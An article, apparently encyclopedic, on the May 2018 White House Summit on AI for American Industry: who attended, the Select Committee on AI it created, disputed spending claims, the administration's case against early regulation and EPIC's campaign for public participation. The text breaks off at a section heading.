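# The May 2018 White House Summit on Artificial Intelligence for American Industry

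## What the summit was and who attended

The White House Summit on Artificial Intelligence for American Industry was a one-day meeting, closed to the press, held in Washington on 10 May 2018. More than 100 company executives, academics and federal officials came to discuss research, jobs and regulation. Michael Kratsios, deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, hosted the summit. In his opening speech he announced the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of senior federal research officials, and told the companies that the government would mostly not interfere with them. It was the first summit on AI under President Donald Trump, who had taken office in January 2017 and had said very little about the technology.

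### The institutions behind it

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) organised the summit. Congress established OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. It also coordinates science policy among federal agencies and helps the White House budget office review research spending each year, according to Purdue University's *White House artificial intelligence summit includes Purdue expert* (2018).

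Much of that coordination runs through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level body that the president chairs. President Bill Clinton created it by executive order in 1993. An executive order is a presidential instruction that binds federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. A presidential memorandum is a similar but less formal instruction.

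OSTP had no director on the day of the summit. The director usually also serves as the president's science adviser, and Trump had not nominated anyone in more than 15 months. Bill Gates said that Trump had offered him the adviser's job and that he had turned it down. Trump announced his choice, the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier, on 1 August 2018. By then the post had been vacant for nearly 600 days, by far the longest vacancy in its history (Thomas and Ambrose, 2018, *Trump Picks Meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier to Lead White House Science Office*). OSTP's staff had also shrunk, from about 135 under President Barack Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, to about 50, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Science Advisor, Age 31, Has a Political Science Degree*.

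That left Kratsios in charge in practice. He was 31, had studied politics at Princeton and had worked as chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel, a Trump supporter. Government Executive (2018) called him the de facto science adviser, but without the influence an official one might have. His formal position was weaker than most of the coverage suggested. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Summit Gathering Academia, Business and Government* (2018) first described him as OSTP's acting director, but was corrected after a senior official explained that Ted Wackler, a career civil servant, was performing the director's duties. Kratsios was confirmed as director on 25 March 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026).

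### Federal interest in AI before the summit

The Obama administration had already done some work on AI. In 2016 it held a series of workshops, beginning in Seattle, that led to a 58-page report calling for better information sharing, more training and targeted support for research, as GeekWire recounted. The report came out that October, weeks before the election. It advised agencies to consider a body modelled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, to support similar work on AI, and urged them to make training data open, according to FedScoop's *AI at the White House*. The Obama White House also warned against rushing to add regulations, though it wanted assurances that AI systems would operate safely and in a well-understood way.

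The new administration did not take up the subject. In early 2017 Steven Mnuchin, the new treasury secretary, told reporters that AI was "not even on my radar screen" and that its real effects, including on jobs, were 50 to 100 years away. The technology industry swiftly condemned the remark, Romm and Harwell wrote on the eve of the summit in *White House will host Amazon, Facebook, Ford and other major companies*.

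OSTP's approach to AI grew out of its dealings with other industries. In June 2017 it held a similar meeting with drone companies and firms working on 5G mobile networks, and in October Trump signed a memorandum meant to speed up drone testing. In a speech that December, Kratsios said that innovators who ran into rules should tell his office, whose mission was to "get those roadblocks out of the way." Under the draft plan for the AI summit, guests' comments would likewise inform federal efforts to keep the country's lead.

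Foreign governments' plans added some urgency to the summit. China had announced in July 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in April 2018 Britain and the European Union announced large investments in AI.

### What happened on the day

After the speech, the guests divided into two sets of breakout sessions. One set covered issues common to all industries: research and development (R&D), the workforce, and regulatory barriers. The other covered individual sectors: food and agriculture, energy and manufacturing, financial services, healthcare, and transportation and logistics. Daniela Rus, who directs the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sat on panels about the future of transportation and research partnerships between government and industry, according to MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL director invited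 to White House AI summit*.

With no press in the room, the main record is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018). In it OSTP set out four takeaways:

- **Research.** Attendees discussed a "free market approach" that combines government, industry and universities, and looked at new public-private partnerships to speed up AI R&D.
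- **Workforce.** AI creates new kinds of jobs, while many existing occupations "will significantly change or become obsolete." Attendees discussed science and mathematics teaching from childhood on, technical apprenticeships, reskilling and lifelong learning.
- **Barriers to innovation.** Heavy regulation, in OSTP's words, does not stop innovation but moves it overseas. Participants talked about keeping American leadership, working with allies on research and helping the public to understand AI.
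- **Uses in particular sectors.** Industry leaders told one another, and the officials present, how they were using AI.

The takeaways are good evidence of what OSTP wanted to discuss, but much weaker evidence of what people said. OSTP attributed no view to any guest, recorded no disagreement and gave no recommendations. The headings of the first three takeaways also match, nearly word for word, the topics in the draft agenda that FedScoop described before the summit.

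Some guests described their own contributions. Arvind Krishna, the director of IBM Research, said he had stressed that AI should be able to explain its predictions "so people can trust it," according to a Bloomberg story that the South China Morning Post also ran as *White House assures Google, Facebook AI won't get heavy hand*. In the same story, Brian Krzanich, Intel's chief executive, called privacy, cybersecurity, ethics and the effect on employment "worthy of careful analysis," but he did so in a written statement and may not have raised them at the summit. GeekWire also reported that privacy was on the agenda because of the recent scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in politics. Of these subjects, only employment appears among OSTP's four takeaways.

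### The guests

Sources differ on how many companies attended. Reuters (2018) reported more than 30 major companies, the Washington Post's preview by Romm and Harwell gave 38, and Bloomberg reported more than 40. FedScoop counted 41 companies and 10 academics on an attendee list from the White House. Late changes to the list may explain some of the differences. If FedScoop's figures are about right, either many companies sent several people or federal officials made up close to half of the attendees.

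It is also worth separating the executives who certainly came from those who only planned to. Reports from the day or soon after place four in the room:

- Krzanich of Intel
- Krishna of IBM
- Ian Buck, who ran the data-centre business of the chipmaker Nvidia
- Bill Mannel, who ran high-performance computing and AI at Hewlett Packard Enterprise

Several others were expected to attend, but only advance reports support their presence. Facebook said it would send Jérôme Pesenti, its vice president of AI, and Amazon said it would send Rohit Prasad, head scientist for its Alexa voice assistant, according to Bloomberg's *Google, Amazon, Facebook to Attend White House AI Meeting* (2018). Two days before the summit, *White House to hold artificial intelligence meeting with companies* (Shepardson, 2018) reported that Google research scientist Greg Corrado and the technology chiefs of Ford and Boeing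 were also due to take part. Paul Daugherty, the technology chief of the consulting firm Accenture, was expected too. Reports from the day itself mention all of these companies except Accenture, but do not confirm whom they sent.

Microsoft attended, and Oracle was on the list. Most of the other names come from outside the technology industry, which fits the summit's title. Ford, Boeing, Mastercard, Goldman Sachs and United Airlines appear in accounts written on the day or just after. Lists from before or during the event add the following:

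- in finance, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, with Citigroup named in Fox Business' *Amazon, Facebook execs attending White House artificial intelligence summit*
- in health, Johnson & Johnson, Pfizer, CVS Health and Quest Diagnostics
- in farming and food, Monsanto, John Deere and Land O'Lakes
- in manufacturing and retail, General Electric, Whirlpool and Walmart

That makes 28 named companies in all, technology firms included, so something like a dozen are unaccounted for.

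Eight universities sent people: the California Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech, MIT, Purdue, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Michigan. Besides Rus, MIT's attendees included Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies technology and work. Purdue sent Tomás Díaz de la Rubia, chief scientist of its Discovery Park research complex. The presidents of Caltech and Carnegie Mellon were due to attend.

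According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, senior officials attended from the Departments of Defense, Treasury, Commerce, Labor, Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, and Health and Human Services, as well as the National Science Foundation and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Energy Department's officials included Paul Dabbar, the under secretary for science, according to the department's *Under Secretary Paul Dabbar Participates in White House Summit* (2018). Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and senior adviser, and Andrew Bremberg, who headed the Domestic Policy Council, attended from the White House. Trump seems not to have attended. Meyer and Murray (2018), writing in *AI, ZTE, RBS and BT* on the morning of the event, saw no sign that he was taking part.

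The known guests came from firms that build AI, firms that buy it, universities that research it, and agencies that fund some of that research or regulate AI's uses. *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (Vanian, 2018) reported that Buck wanted the government to significantly increase its support for fundamental research. Krzanich asked for a national strategy with more research money and easier access to government data. Fox Business' *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI* counted Dean Garfield, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Google and Amazon, among the attendees and quoted him welcoming the White House's attention as "better late than never."

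No union, consumer organisation or civil-liberties group appears in any of these accounts. A month after the summit, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington privacy group, wrote in a records request to the National Science Foundation that the White House had not identified any attendees from privacy or other public interest groups (EPIC, 2018). About a dozen names are missing, so a complete list could still show that such groups attended. But FedScoop described the White House's list as one of companies and academics, so a union official would have had to attend in some other capacity. The Department of Labor attended as part of the government, not as a representative of workers.

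### Jobs and training

The absence of unions matters most for the subject of work, which took up much of the day. In *Innovation, workers, and military advantage* (Blackman, 2018), Mannel recalled that the conversation often turned to AI replacing some types of workers, but that most participants, himself included, expected a net gain in jobs. His is the only such account of the mood, and he worked for a company that sold AI systems and had trouble filling its own AI vacancies. Daugherty of Accenture had been less optimistic before the summit. He expected job losses in the short and medium term, and thought the hard part would be matching people to the new jobs and training them.

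Kratsios sided with neither of them outright. He said AI would improve safety and productivity and create new industries, but that "to a certain degree, job displacement is inevitable" and "we can't sit idle, hoping eventually the market will sort it out." This was a real change of position from Mnuchin's remark a year earlier. It was also a little at odds with the rest of the speech, in which Kratsios trusted the market with almost everything.

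He then listed what the administration was doing about it:

| Measure | Date | Money | Status at the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on industry-recognised apprenticeships, with a cabinet-level task force | June 2017 | No figure given | In force |
| Presidential memorandum on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and computer science education | September 2017 | $200 million in federal grants, plus $300 million from industry | In force |
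| Pell grants (federal aid for students) for short retraining courses | "More recently" | No figure given | Proposal |
| Wider broadband access, so that more people can study online | Undated | No figure given | Proposal |
| Five-year plan to coordinate federal STEM programmes | Due later in 2018 | No figure given | In preparation |

Both measures in force were at least seven months old, and Kratsios announced no new money for workers. The one large sum he cited, "half a billion dollars" of investment in STEM education created "overnight," combined a federal commitment of at least $200 million a year with an industry pledge for which he gave no time span. The federal money was for education in STEM and computing, which might help fill the 500,000 open computing jobs he mentioned but does much less for a mid-career driver or clerk.

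The apprenticeships and the Pell grant proposal came closer to addressing that problem. Kratsios argued for them by saying that a four-year degree is not right for everyone and may not be practical for experienced workers. MIT Technology Review's *The White House says a new AI task force will protect workers* described the apprenticeship order and the education memorandum as relatively small steps, and noted that experts did not know how easily displaced workers could retrain for high-tech jobs.

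## The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence

The committee Kratsios announced in his speech was meant to coordinate the AI work the government was already funding. Its charter gave it no budget and no authority over companies.

### What the charter allowed

Three officials signed the charter and became the committee's co-chairs: Kratsios for OSTP, France Córdova for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and Steven Walker for DARPA. According to the charter from the National Science and Technology Council, the committee's purpose was to help the council "improve the overall effectiveness and productivity" of federal AI research. Its scope took in robotics, computer vision, language processing and biometric identification, along with "significant national and international policy matters" that involved more than one agency. That last phrase could have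 covered almost anything, but the committee's five functions were much narrower:

1. Help agencies plan and coordinate their AI R&D, and keep one another informed.
2. Identify priorities that agencies share, including research critical to national security, and recommend priorities for the administration.
3. Encourage agencies to start AI programmes, including partnerships with universities and companies, that would help competitiveness, growth and jobs.
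4. Look for ways to improve federal datasets and to give outside researchers more access to federal data and computers.
5. Work with the NSTC's other committees and help interagency groups get their documents cleared.

The fourth function probably mattered most to the summit's guests. Kratsios told them that AI research depends on "immense amounts of training data" and that the government could release its own data without compromising privacy or security. He also wanted researchers to have more access to the national laboratories. Fox Business reported that Buck of Nvidia supported releasing more government data. But even here the committee could only identify opportunities, and the agencies that held the data would have to release it.

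Besides the co-chairs, the members were the under secretaries responsible for standards and technology at Commerce, for research and engineering at Defense, and for science at Energy, along with the director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. The National Security Council, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the federal chief information officer's staff and OSTP sent representatives. Three departments that had sent officials to the summit had no seat on the committee at first: Labor, the department most concerned with displaced workers; Transportation, which oversees driverless cars; and Health and Human Services, which oversees medical devices. The co-chairs could add agencies later.

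None of the five functions let the committee make rules, spend money or supervise companies. Its influence depended on its members, who could act on its advice within their own agencies. OMB's seat also gave the committee access to the people who assemble the president's budget, though Congress would still have to approve any spending. The committee could take occasional advice from private-sector groups, as far as the law on federal advisory committees allowed. The charter had no similar provision for the general public, and EPIC and others soon campaigned to change that. The charter was to expire on 31 December 2020, three weeks before the end of Trump's term.

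FedScoop's early report, *White House announces creation of Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, wrongly listed OSTP as the only chair and placed the committee inside the NSTC's technology committee. A later White House description of the NSTC listed the select committee as one of two special committees, alongside the council's six primary committees.

### The older subcommittee

The government already had a group for coordinating AI work, the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which the Obama administration had chartered in 2016. The archived White House's *NSTC Committee on Technology* lists it among the technology committee's subgroups. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said at the summit that the Select Committee would direct this subcommittee, which would continue as a "community of practice" for federal AI researchers.

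The main change in 2018 was therefore the rank of the people involved. Deputies and assistant directors ran the subcommittee, while agency directors and under secretaries sat on the Select Committee. This mattered because directors can redirect research programmes, which deputies often cannot do, but the change was smaller than one might have expected from the announcement of a new body.

### The spending claims

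The most prominent claim about research funding that OSTP published with the announcement was that federal investment in unclassified R&D for "AI and related technologies" had grown by more than 40% since 2015. OSTP listed this among the Trump administration's priorities, but Obama was president throughout 2015 and 2016, and he also proposed the budgets for fiscal 2016 and 2017. Trump's first full budget request was for fiscal 2018, which was only about half over on the day of the summit. OSTP did not give the last year of its comparison. If it was 2017, all of the growth came in years for which Obama had proposed the budget.

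The total is also hard to determine. Kratsios said that the government had spent "billions" on unclassified AI R&D in 2017, plus another billion on high-performance computing, but gave no exact figure. The total also depends on what counts as AI. NSF slides that EPIC (2021) obtained through a records request put the foundation's AI spending at nearly $450 million in fiscal 2018, but only a little over $100 million of that was labeled "core" AI research. The rest went to applications, systems and infrastructure. A broad definition is defensible, since AI research needs computers, but it makes a growth rate for "AI and related technologies" hard to interpret. The administration requested $2.8 billion for AI R&D in fiscal 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), so the 2017 total was probably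 near the low end of "billions".

Kratsios also said that an August 2017 memo to agencies, which he wrote with the budget director, Mick Mulvaney, was the first to prioritise autonomous systems, machine learning and quantum computing. OSTP added that Trump's budget request for fiscal 2019 was the first to name AI as an administration research priority. Both claims may well be true, but they concern the wording of budget documents. A slide in *A perspective on Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence* (Kurose, 2018) indicates that the sentence Kratsios quoted from the request, "AI holds the potential to transform the lives of Americans," comes from its volume of supporting analysis. The Obama administration had already published a strategic plan for AI research in October 2016. The fiscal 2019 budget was still only a request, and although Kratsios said that it sought "significant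 increases" for AI and high-performance computing, he did not say how large they were.

### Was it enough?

Critics thought a coordinating committee was a weak response to other countries' efforts. AIwire's *U.S. Forms AI Brain Trust* (2018) described it as a response to calls for a formal American strategy while China and other nations were putting billions into research. MIT Technology Review called it a relatively small gesture and pointed out that the administration wanted to stay ahead but was reluctant to produce an overall plan or new funding. New immigration rules were also making it harder for foreign AI experts to work in the United States. Krzanich's request for a national strategy shows that at least one summit guest wanted more than a committee.

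Two former Obama officials complained mostly about lost time. Robert Seamans, a former White House economist then teaching at New York University, called the period before the summit "a huge missed opportunity." Holdren said the late start reflected wider doubts about the administration's commitment to technology, and cited the vacancy in his old job. Both had an obvious interest in how the administration compared with their own. Seamans wanted officials to discuss the effects of AI on consumers and workers, and to make it easier for startups to compete with the few large companies that held most of the data, but he did not want a centralised plan.

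The foreign plans were ambitious. China meant to reach its 2030 goal through skills, research and education, and a US Congressional Research Service report in April 2018 described it as a "leading competitor" in military uses of AI. The European Union's target of at least $24 billion through 2020 included both government and company spending, whereas Kratsios's "billions" covered only unclassified federal spending. Most American spending on AI was private, as he pointed out, so comparing the two figures makes the United States look further behind than it was. The critics had a better case on planning, because China had a national plan with a target date while the United States had a research plan from the previous administration.

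Kratsios answered that the United States was already winning. In his speech, he said it had nearly twice as many AI startups as its closest competitor, three-quarters of the world's 100 most promising AI startups, and the top eight universities for AI. He credited these figures to "industry studies" and "international studies" without naming any. Naveen Rao, who led Intel's AI products unit, agreed that the country was ahead, but said its lead had "happened organically," with help from decades of earlier investment, and that other countries were now getting organised. Rao's point is stronger, because a lead built on past investment does not show that current efforts are enough to keep it.

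Kratsios faced these questions again at an MIT Technology Review conference on the future of work, held while OSTP still had no director. According to Fox Business' *Trump tech adviser defends commitment to tech research*, he said the administration was committed to American leadership in AI and that a smaller OSTP was closer to its historical size, but he avoided questions about what Trump thought of the technology.

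Industry was mostly pleased. Garfield was mildly critical, saying "better late than never," but he and other attendees said they were optimistic, partly because the administration was easing rules on drones and self-driving vehicles. In an email that EPIC (2018) obtained, Kratsios wrote that the summit had been "well received by industry and academia."

### First meetings and the 2019 research plan

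The committee first met on 27 June 2018. EPIC's *White House Organizes Secret Meeting on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published in June, put the meeting in that week. EPIC's August page on the emails gave May instead, perhaps because EPIC confused the meeting with the summit. The committee's own account, in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018), gives June. The exact day comes from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networking, which recorded a decision by the committee on 27 June. That was a Wednesday, the weekday given in Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018).

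Members discussed the Energy Department's new Summit supercomputer, the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and a research partnership between DARPA and NSF. They also made two organisational decisions:

- The older machine learning subcommittee became the Select Committee's "implementation arm." Defense One reported that members had established it that day, but NITRD more accurately called it "recently reconstituted."
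- A new working group within NITRD would coordinate the agencies' spending on AI research. The Obama administration's 2016 plan had recommended such a group, so one of the committee's first acts was to carry out its predecessors' advice.

The committee's most concrete project was to update that 2016 plan. In September 2018, after EPIC petitioned for public participation, NITRD's coordination office asked for public comments on the committee's behalf in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2018). The committee discussed a summary of the responses at its second meeting, on 30 November. It then instructed the subcommittee and the new working group, which was to draft the new plan and work out how to track whether agencies followed it. The updated National AI R&D Strategic Plan came out in 2019. The Select Committee commissioned and steered it, but more junior officials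 drafted it. The committee had met twice in almost seven months, about as often as one would expect given that its members all had agencies to run.

### The National AI Initiative Act

The Select Committee's charter was due to lapse on 31 December 2020. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law the next day, 1 January 2021, as part of the annual defence bill. By its own account in *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee led the work on the act.

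Congress did not name the Select Committee in the section on coordination. Under the U.S. Code, OSTP's director must "establish or designate" an interagency committee through the NSTC, which left the choice of committee to the White House. Later that January the White House announced that it was expanding the Select Committee, making it permanent and giving it this role. It also opened a National AI Initiative Office, which under the Act would provide the interagency committee with staff support. The new role differed from the old one in several ways:

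| | Select Committee under the 2018 charter | Interagency committee under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Action by the NSTC | Statute |
| Co-chairs | OSTP, NSF and DARPA | OSTP, with Commerce, NSF or Energy in yearly rotation |
| Main duties | Advise on priorities, coordinate agencies, find ways to share data and computing | Write a strategic plan and update it at least every three years; propose a joint budget and report to Congress every year |
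| End date | 31 December 2020 | None of its own, but the Initiative ends on 1 January 2031 |

The Act made the committee's job more demanding by requiring the strategic plan to cover research on ethics, safety, security and bias, which the 2018 charter had left out. Congress could check on the work through the yearly report. The committee still could not regulate companies, and it could only propose a budget to OMB. Calling the committee "permanent" was an overstatement, because the Initiative ends after ten years under the U.S. Code and a later administration could assign the role to a different committee without changing the law.

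### Whether it still operates

It is unclear whether the Select Committee still meets in 2026. The NITRD working group that it approved in 2018, since renamed the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group, now coordinates AI research across 32 agencies, according to NITRD, but the Select Committee does not appear on the group's page. In May 2026 the NSTC published the annual report that the Act requires from the interagency committee, but the NITRD subcommittee, a separate body, produced it. The Select Committee may have gone dormant, or the White House may only have merged two overlapping reports to save effort. The law still requires an interagency committee.

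Congress may soon revisit the arrangement. The House Science Committee held a hearing in January 2026, with Kratsios as the only witness, to help prepare a bill reauthorising the Act. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Written Submission for the Record* (2026), a letter for that hearing, argued that the Act should be reauthorised because too many federal AI projects rely on coordination by the executive branch and need a more durable basis in law.

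## The case against early regulation and the objections to it

Kratsios turned to regulation in the last part of his speech, after describing the government's work on jobs and research. He told the companies that often the most useful thing the government could do was "get out of the way." His reasons were mostly about timing and competition, and some are much stronger than others.

### The argument

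Kratsios did not lay the case out formally, but the text that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published contains five claims:

1. AI is "still in its infancy" and will take decades to develop fully, as earlier inventions did.
2. Most of its benefits and challenges are unknown, which is "no excuse for preemptive government intervention."
3. Central rules, or "command-control policies," will "never be able to keep up."
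4. Barriers to innovation do not stop the future but make it "move overseas."
5. The United States should not limit itself with international commitments "rooted in fear" of worst cases.

He concluded that scientists and technologists should be free to develop their inventions "to the greatest degree possible." He also promised that America would approach AI "prudently," so he did not rule out all regulation.

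These claims support two different policies, postponing regulation and avoiding it altogether. If AI is young and its effects are unknown, the government has a reason to wait, but that reason weakens as people learn what the technology does. If rules are always too slow and always drive companies abroad, the government should avoid them even after the harms are well documented. Kratsios did not say which policy he wanted or what evidence would change his mind.

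The claim about unknown harms is the weakest. Not knowing what the harms will be is a good reason not to write detailed rules, since legislators may aim at the wrong problem, but it is not evidence that the harms will be small. Kratsios said the administration was not in the business of "conquering imaginary beasts" and would not try to solve "problems that don't exist," but if most of the challenges are unknown, nobody can yet say which ones are imaginary. He did foresee harm to jobs, and there he argued for acting early.

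Some problems were already familiar in 2018. In a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee that August, EPIC (2018) listed several from its own lawsuits: secret "risk assessments" of American travellers, tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and a Homeland Security project that tried to detect criminal intent from physiological and behavioural signals. EPIC wrote that the Homeland Security project collapsed once it was clear that it would not work. These were real problems, though all three involved government systems and Kratsios was mainly reassuring companies.

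His argument about the speed of rulemaking was stronger, though it applies much more to detailed technical rules than to general ones. A rule that names a particular technique can be out of date before it takes effect. A duty to test a product before selling it, or to explain a decision to the person it affects, goes out of date more slowly because it does not depend on how the software works.

### Telephones and aeroplanes

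Kratsios supported the case for waiting by saying that the government did not "roll out the red tape" before Edison's lightbulb, "cut the lines" before Alexander Graham Bell's first telephone call, or regulate flight before the Wright brothers took off.

This is true, but it concerns the period before each invention existed. AI was well past that stage. Kratsios himself dated the field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and several companies at the summit were selling AI products.

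A better version of the analogy is that the telephone and the aeroplane both had decades to develop before federal regulation. Bell made his call in 1876, and Congress put interstate telephone companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission 34 years later, in the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910. The Wrights flew in December 1903, and the federal government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft 22 years later, under the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Some states acted sooner in both industries.

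The implications for AI are unclear because they depend on when the count starts. At the summit, the field was 62 years old counting from 1956, and so overdue for regulation by either standard, but less than ten years old counting from the neural network breakthroughs of the early 2010s. The history of flight also fits badly with the idea that rules mainly hinder an industry. Aviation's own leaders had pressed for the 1926 law because they thought the industry could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

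### Rwanda and Raleigh

Kratsios's most concrete example was drones. He said that "what saves lives in Rwanda is banned in Raleigh," with Africans already receiving medicines by drone while "overbearing" American rules kept such flights on the ground.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did restrict drone flights. The rule it issued for small commercial drones in August 2016 did not ordinarily allow flights above people or at night, as the law firm Manatt explained in *DOT Approves Ten Pilot Projects for Advanced Drone Operations*. But the government was already relaxing the restriction, including in the city Kratsios named. On 9 May, the day before the speech, the Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Elaine L. Chao Announces Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration Pilot* (2018) named ten state, local and tribal governments that would test more advanced drone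 flights. The list in Parcel and Postal Technology International includes North Carolina's transport department, in Raleigh. The department's main proposal was a network of medical distribution centres that would use drones, according to State Aviation Journal's *North Carolina DOT Selected for FAA Drone Integration Pilot Program*. Its intended partners included Zipline, which was already flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda.

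The line was still fair at the time, since the ten teams had yet to settle the details with the FAA. Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary, said that data from the pilots would "form the basis of a new regulatory framework," according to AIAA's *DOT Selects Ten Sites For UAV Integration Pilot Program* (2018). The FAA kept control, allowed supervised tests and planned to write better rules. That is a good argument for revising an old rule that blocks a useful product, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a technology with few rules of its own needs more.

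Kratsios also did not name an AI company that had moved abroad to escape American regulation, and his own figures on startups suggested that companies were staying. The consumer group Public Citizen (2025) later made this objection to OSTP, arguing that the record valuations of OpenAI, Anthropic and others under existing law contradicted the claim that regulation chills innovation. The valuations are decent evidence that ordinary laws against fraud and discrimination have not driven AI companies away. They do not show what strict rules written for AI would do, because the federal government had imposed few of them, and Kratsios could cite the same valuations as proof that his approach worked.

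### Regulators that already covered AI

A White House fact sheet issued with the speech gave three examples of "removing barriers to AI innovation":

- The Department of Transportation had updated its guidance for driverless cars, which was "non-regulatory" and so bound nobody.
- Trump had signed the memorandum that led to the drone pilots.
- In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the first AI-based diagnostic device for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that is the leading cause of blindness among working-age Americans.

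The FDA example is an odd one for this list because the agency had reviewed a product under its existing powers over medical devices and allowed it onto the market, without removing a barrier. Makers of medical AI therefore already faced a regulator, and at least one had satisfied it before Kratsios warned against intervening too early.

"Preemptive" intervention could therefore only mean new law aimed specifically at AI. The practical question in medicine and aviation was whether existing agencies had suitable rules and enough expertise, while in other fields it was whether existing law covered AI at all. EPIC told the Senate that many new government uses of AI might fall outside the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how federal agencies handle personal data.

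Kratsios's stance on international commitments was also milder in practice than it sounded. In March 2018, OSTP had negotiated a statement on AI with the other G7 countries. Slides by Kurose, OSTP's assistant director for AI, show that the G7 called trust in AI necessary for growth and said its members would "endeavor" to encourage research, including on ethical considerations. None of this was binding, so it did not conflict with the speech, but it shows that OSTP would accept ethical aims as long as they carried no obligations.

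### How far this departed from Obama's policy

The Obama administration had not regulated AI either. It shared Kratsios's dislike of hasty rules. It asked for assurances of safety, as the South China Morning Post noted, but did not require them. Companies had much the same legal duties under both presidents.

The two administrations differed more in how they responded to what they didn't know. In 2016 Obama's OSTP tried to learn more by holding four public workshops, one of them on safety and control, and inviting comments on AI in general. Its report then recommended research into AI's longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they might bring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, called the result "very promising" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Kratsios offered researchers money,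 data and access to laboratories, but in the speech he proposed no comparable work on risks.

The contrast is limited because the 2016 research plan, which had separate strategies for ethics and for safety, was still the government's plan when he spoke.

### The campaign for public participation

The 2016 consultation also gave critics of the summit a precedent. EPIC had run a similar campaign in 2014, when it and 24 other organisations asked OSTP to accept public comments on a White House big data project, according to EPIC's *White House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

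On 8 June 2018 EPIC (2018) used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency, to ask the National Science Foundation for all its communications about the creation of the Select Committee. It wanted the request handled quickly because the public knew little about why the White House had formed the committee or which private groups would advise it. EPIC also warned that the administration would "seek to eliminate limitations on the use of AI," and quoted Kratsios's promise not to dictate what companies research. That promise was about research, not use, but the rest of his speech made the worry reasonable.

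At the end of June, EPIC called the Select Committee's first session a "secret meeting" and described the summit as "closed to public participation." In September it wrote of a secret meeting in May, which could be the summit or the committee's session with the wrong month. Both meetings were closed, but "secret" is the wrong word for the summit, because newspapers previewed it and OSTP published its opening speech. The word is also a little strong for the committee's session, since the White House issued an account afterwards.

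On 4 July EPIC and its allies wrote to Kratsios. EPIC had organised the letter with the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, according to ACM SIGAI's *White House OSTP Petition* (2018). Supporters also included the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the engineering society IEEE. MeriTalk counted six organisations and more than 80 individuals; EPIC later put the number of individuals at "nearly 100." The supporters asked OSTP to issue a Request for Information (RFI), as it had in 2016, and suggested six questions about AI's harms, the law and related matters.

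### The four missing words

The signatories also wrote that the words "accountability," "transparency," "ethics" and "fairness" do not appear in OSTP's summary report. They are correct, and the words are also absent from the speech and the committee's charter, which are part of the same document. "Privacy" appears once, where Kratsios proposed opening government data in ways that would not compromise "privacy or security."

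The signatories also said that many critical issues "were not discussed" at the summit, which was an overstatement. Krishna of IBM said he had raised explainability there, a form of transparency, and Krzanich of Intel had named ethics, though only in his written statement. The words missing from the report are evidence of what OSTP chose to record. That choice is still revealing, because OSTP had recently negotiated an international statement that mentioned ethics, then left ethics out when describing that statement in the report.

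According to the takeaways, participants wanted to promote awareness of AI so that the public could understand how it works and how it could benefit them, but the takeaways include nothing about asking the public for its views.

### The administration's side

The administration never gave a full public answer to the charge that it had shut people out. The closest it came was in emails that the National Science Foundation released to EPIC in August, in which Kratsios described the summit as well received by industry and academia. EPIC objected that he did not mention the lack of public participation. His statement was probably true, but it covered only the groups he had invited.

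The committee's charter is a partial defence, because it allowed members to take occasional advice from "private-sector groups," which could generously be read to include a nonprofit such as EPIC. But the committee would still have decided which groups to hear from.

The administration was probably acting within the law. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many bodies that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records, but it exempts committees made up wholly of federal employees, and the Select Committee consisted of federal officials.

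In August 2018 Congress created a separate body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. It too met in private, and EPIC sued. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December 2019 that FOIA applied to the commission and in June 2020 that the advisory committee law did as well. He explained that FOIA requires a body to produce existing records on request, while the advisory committee law requires it to document its work as it goes. The commission held its first public meeting in July 2020. EPIC could not use the same law to open the meetings of a committee of officials, so it had to persuade OSTP to consult.

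### The 2018 request for comments

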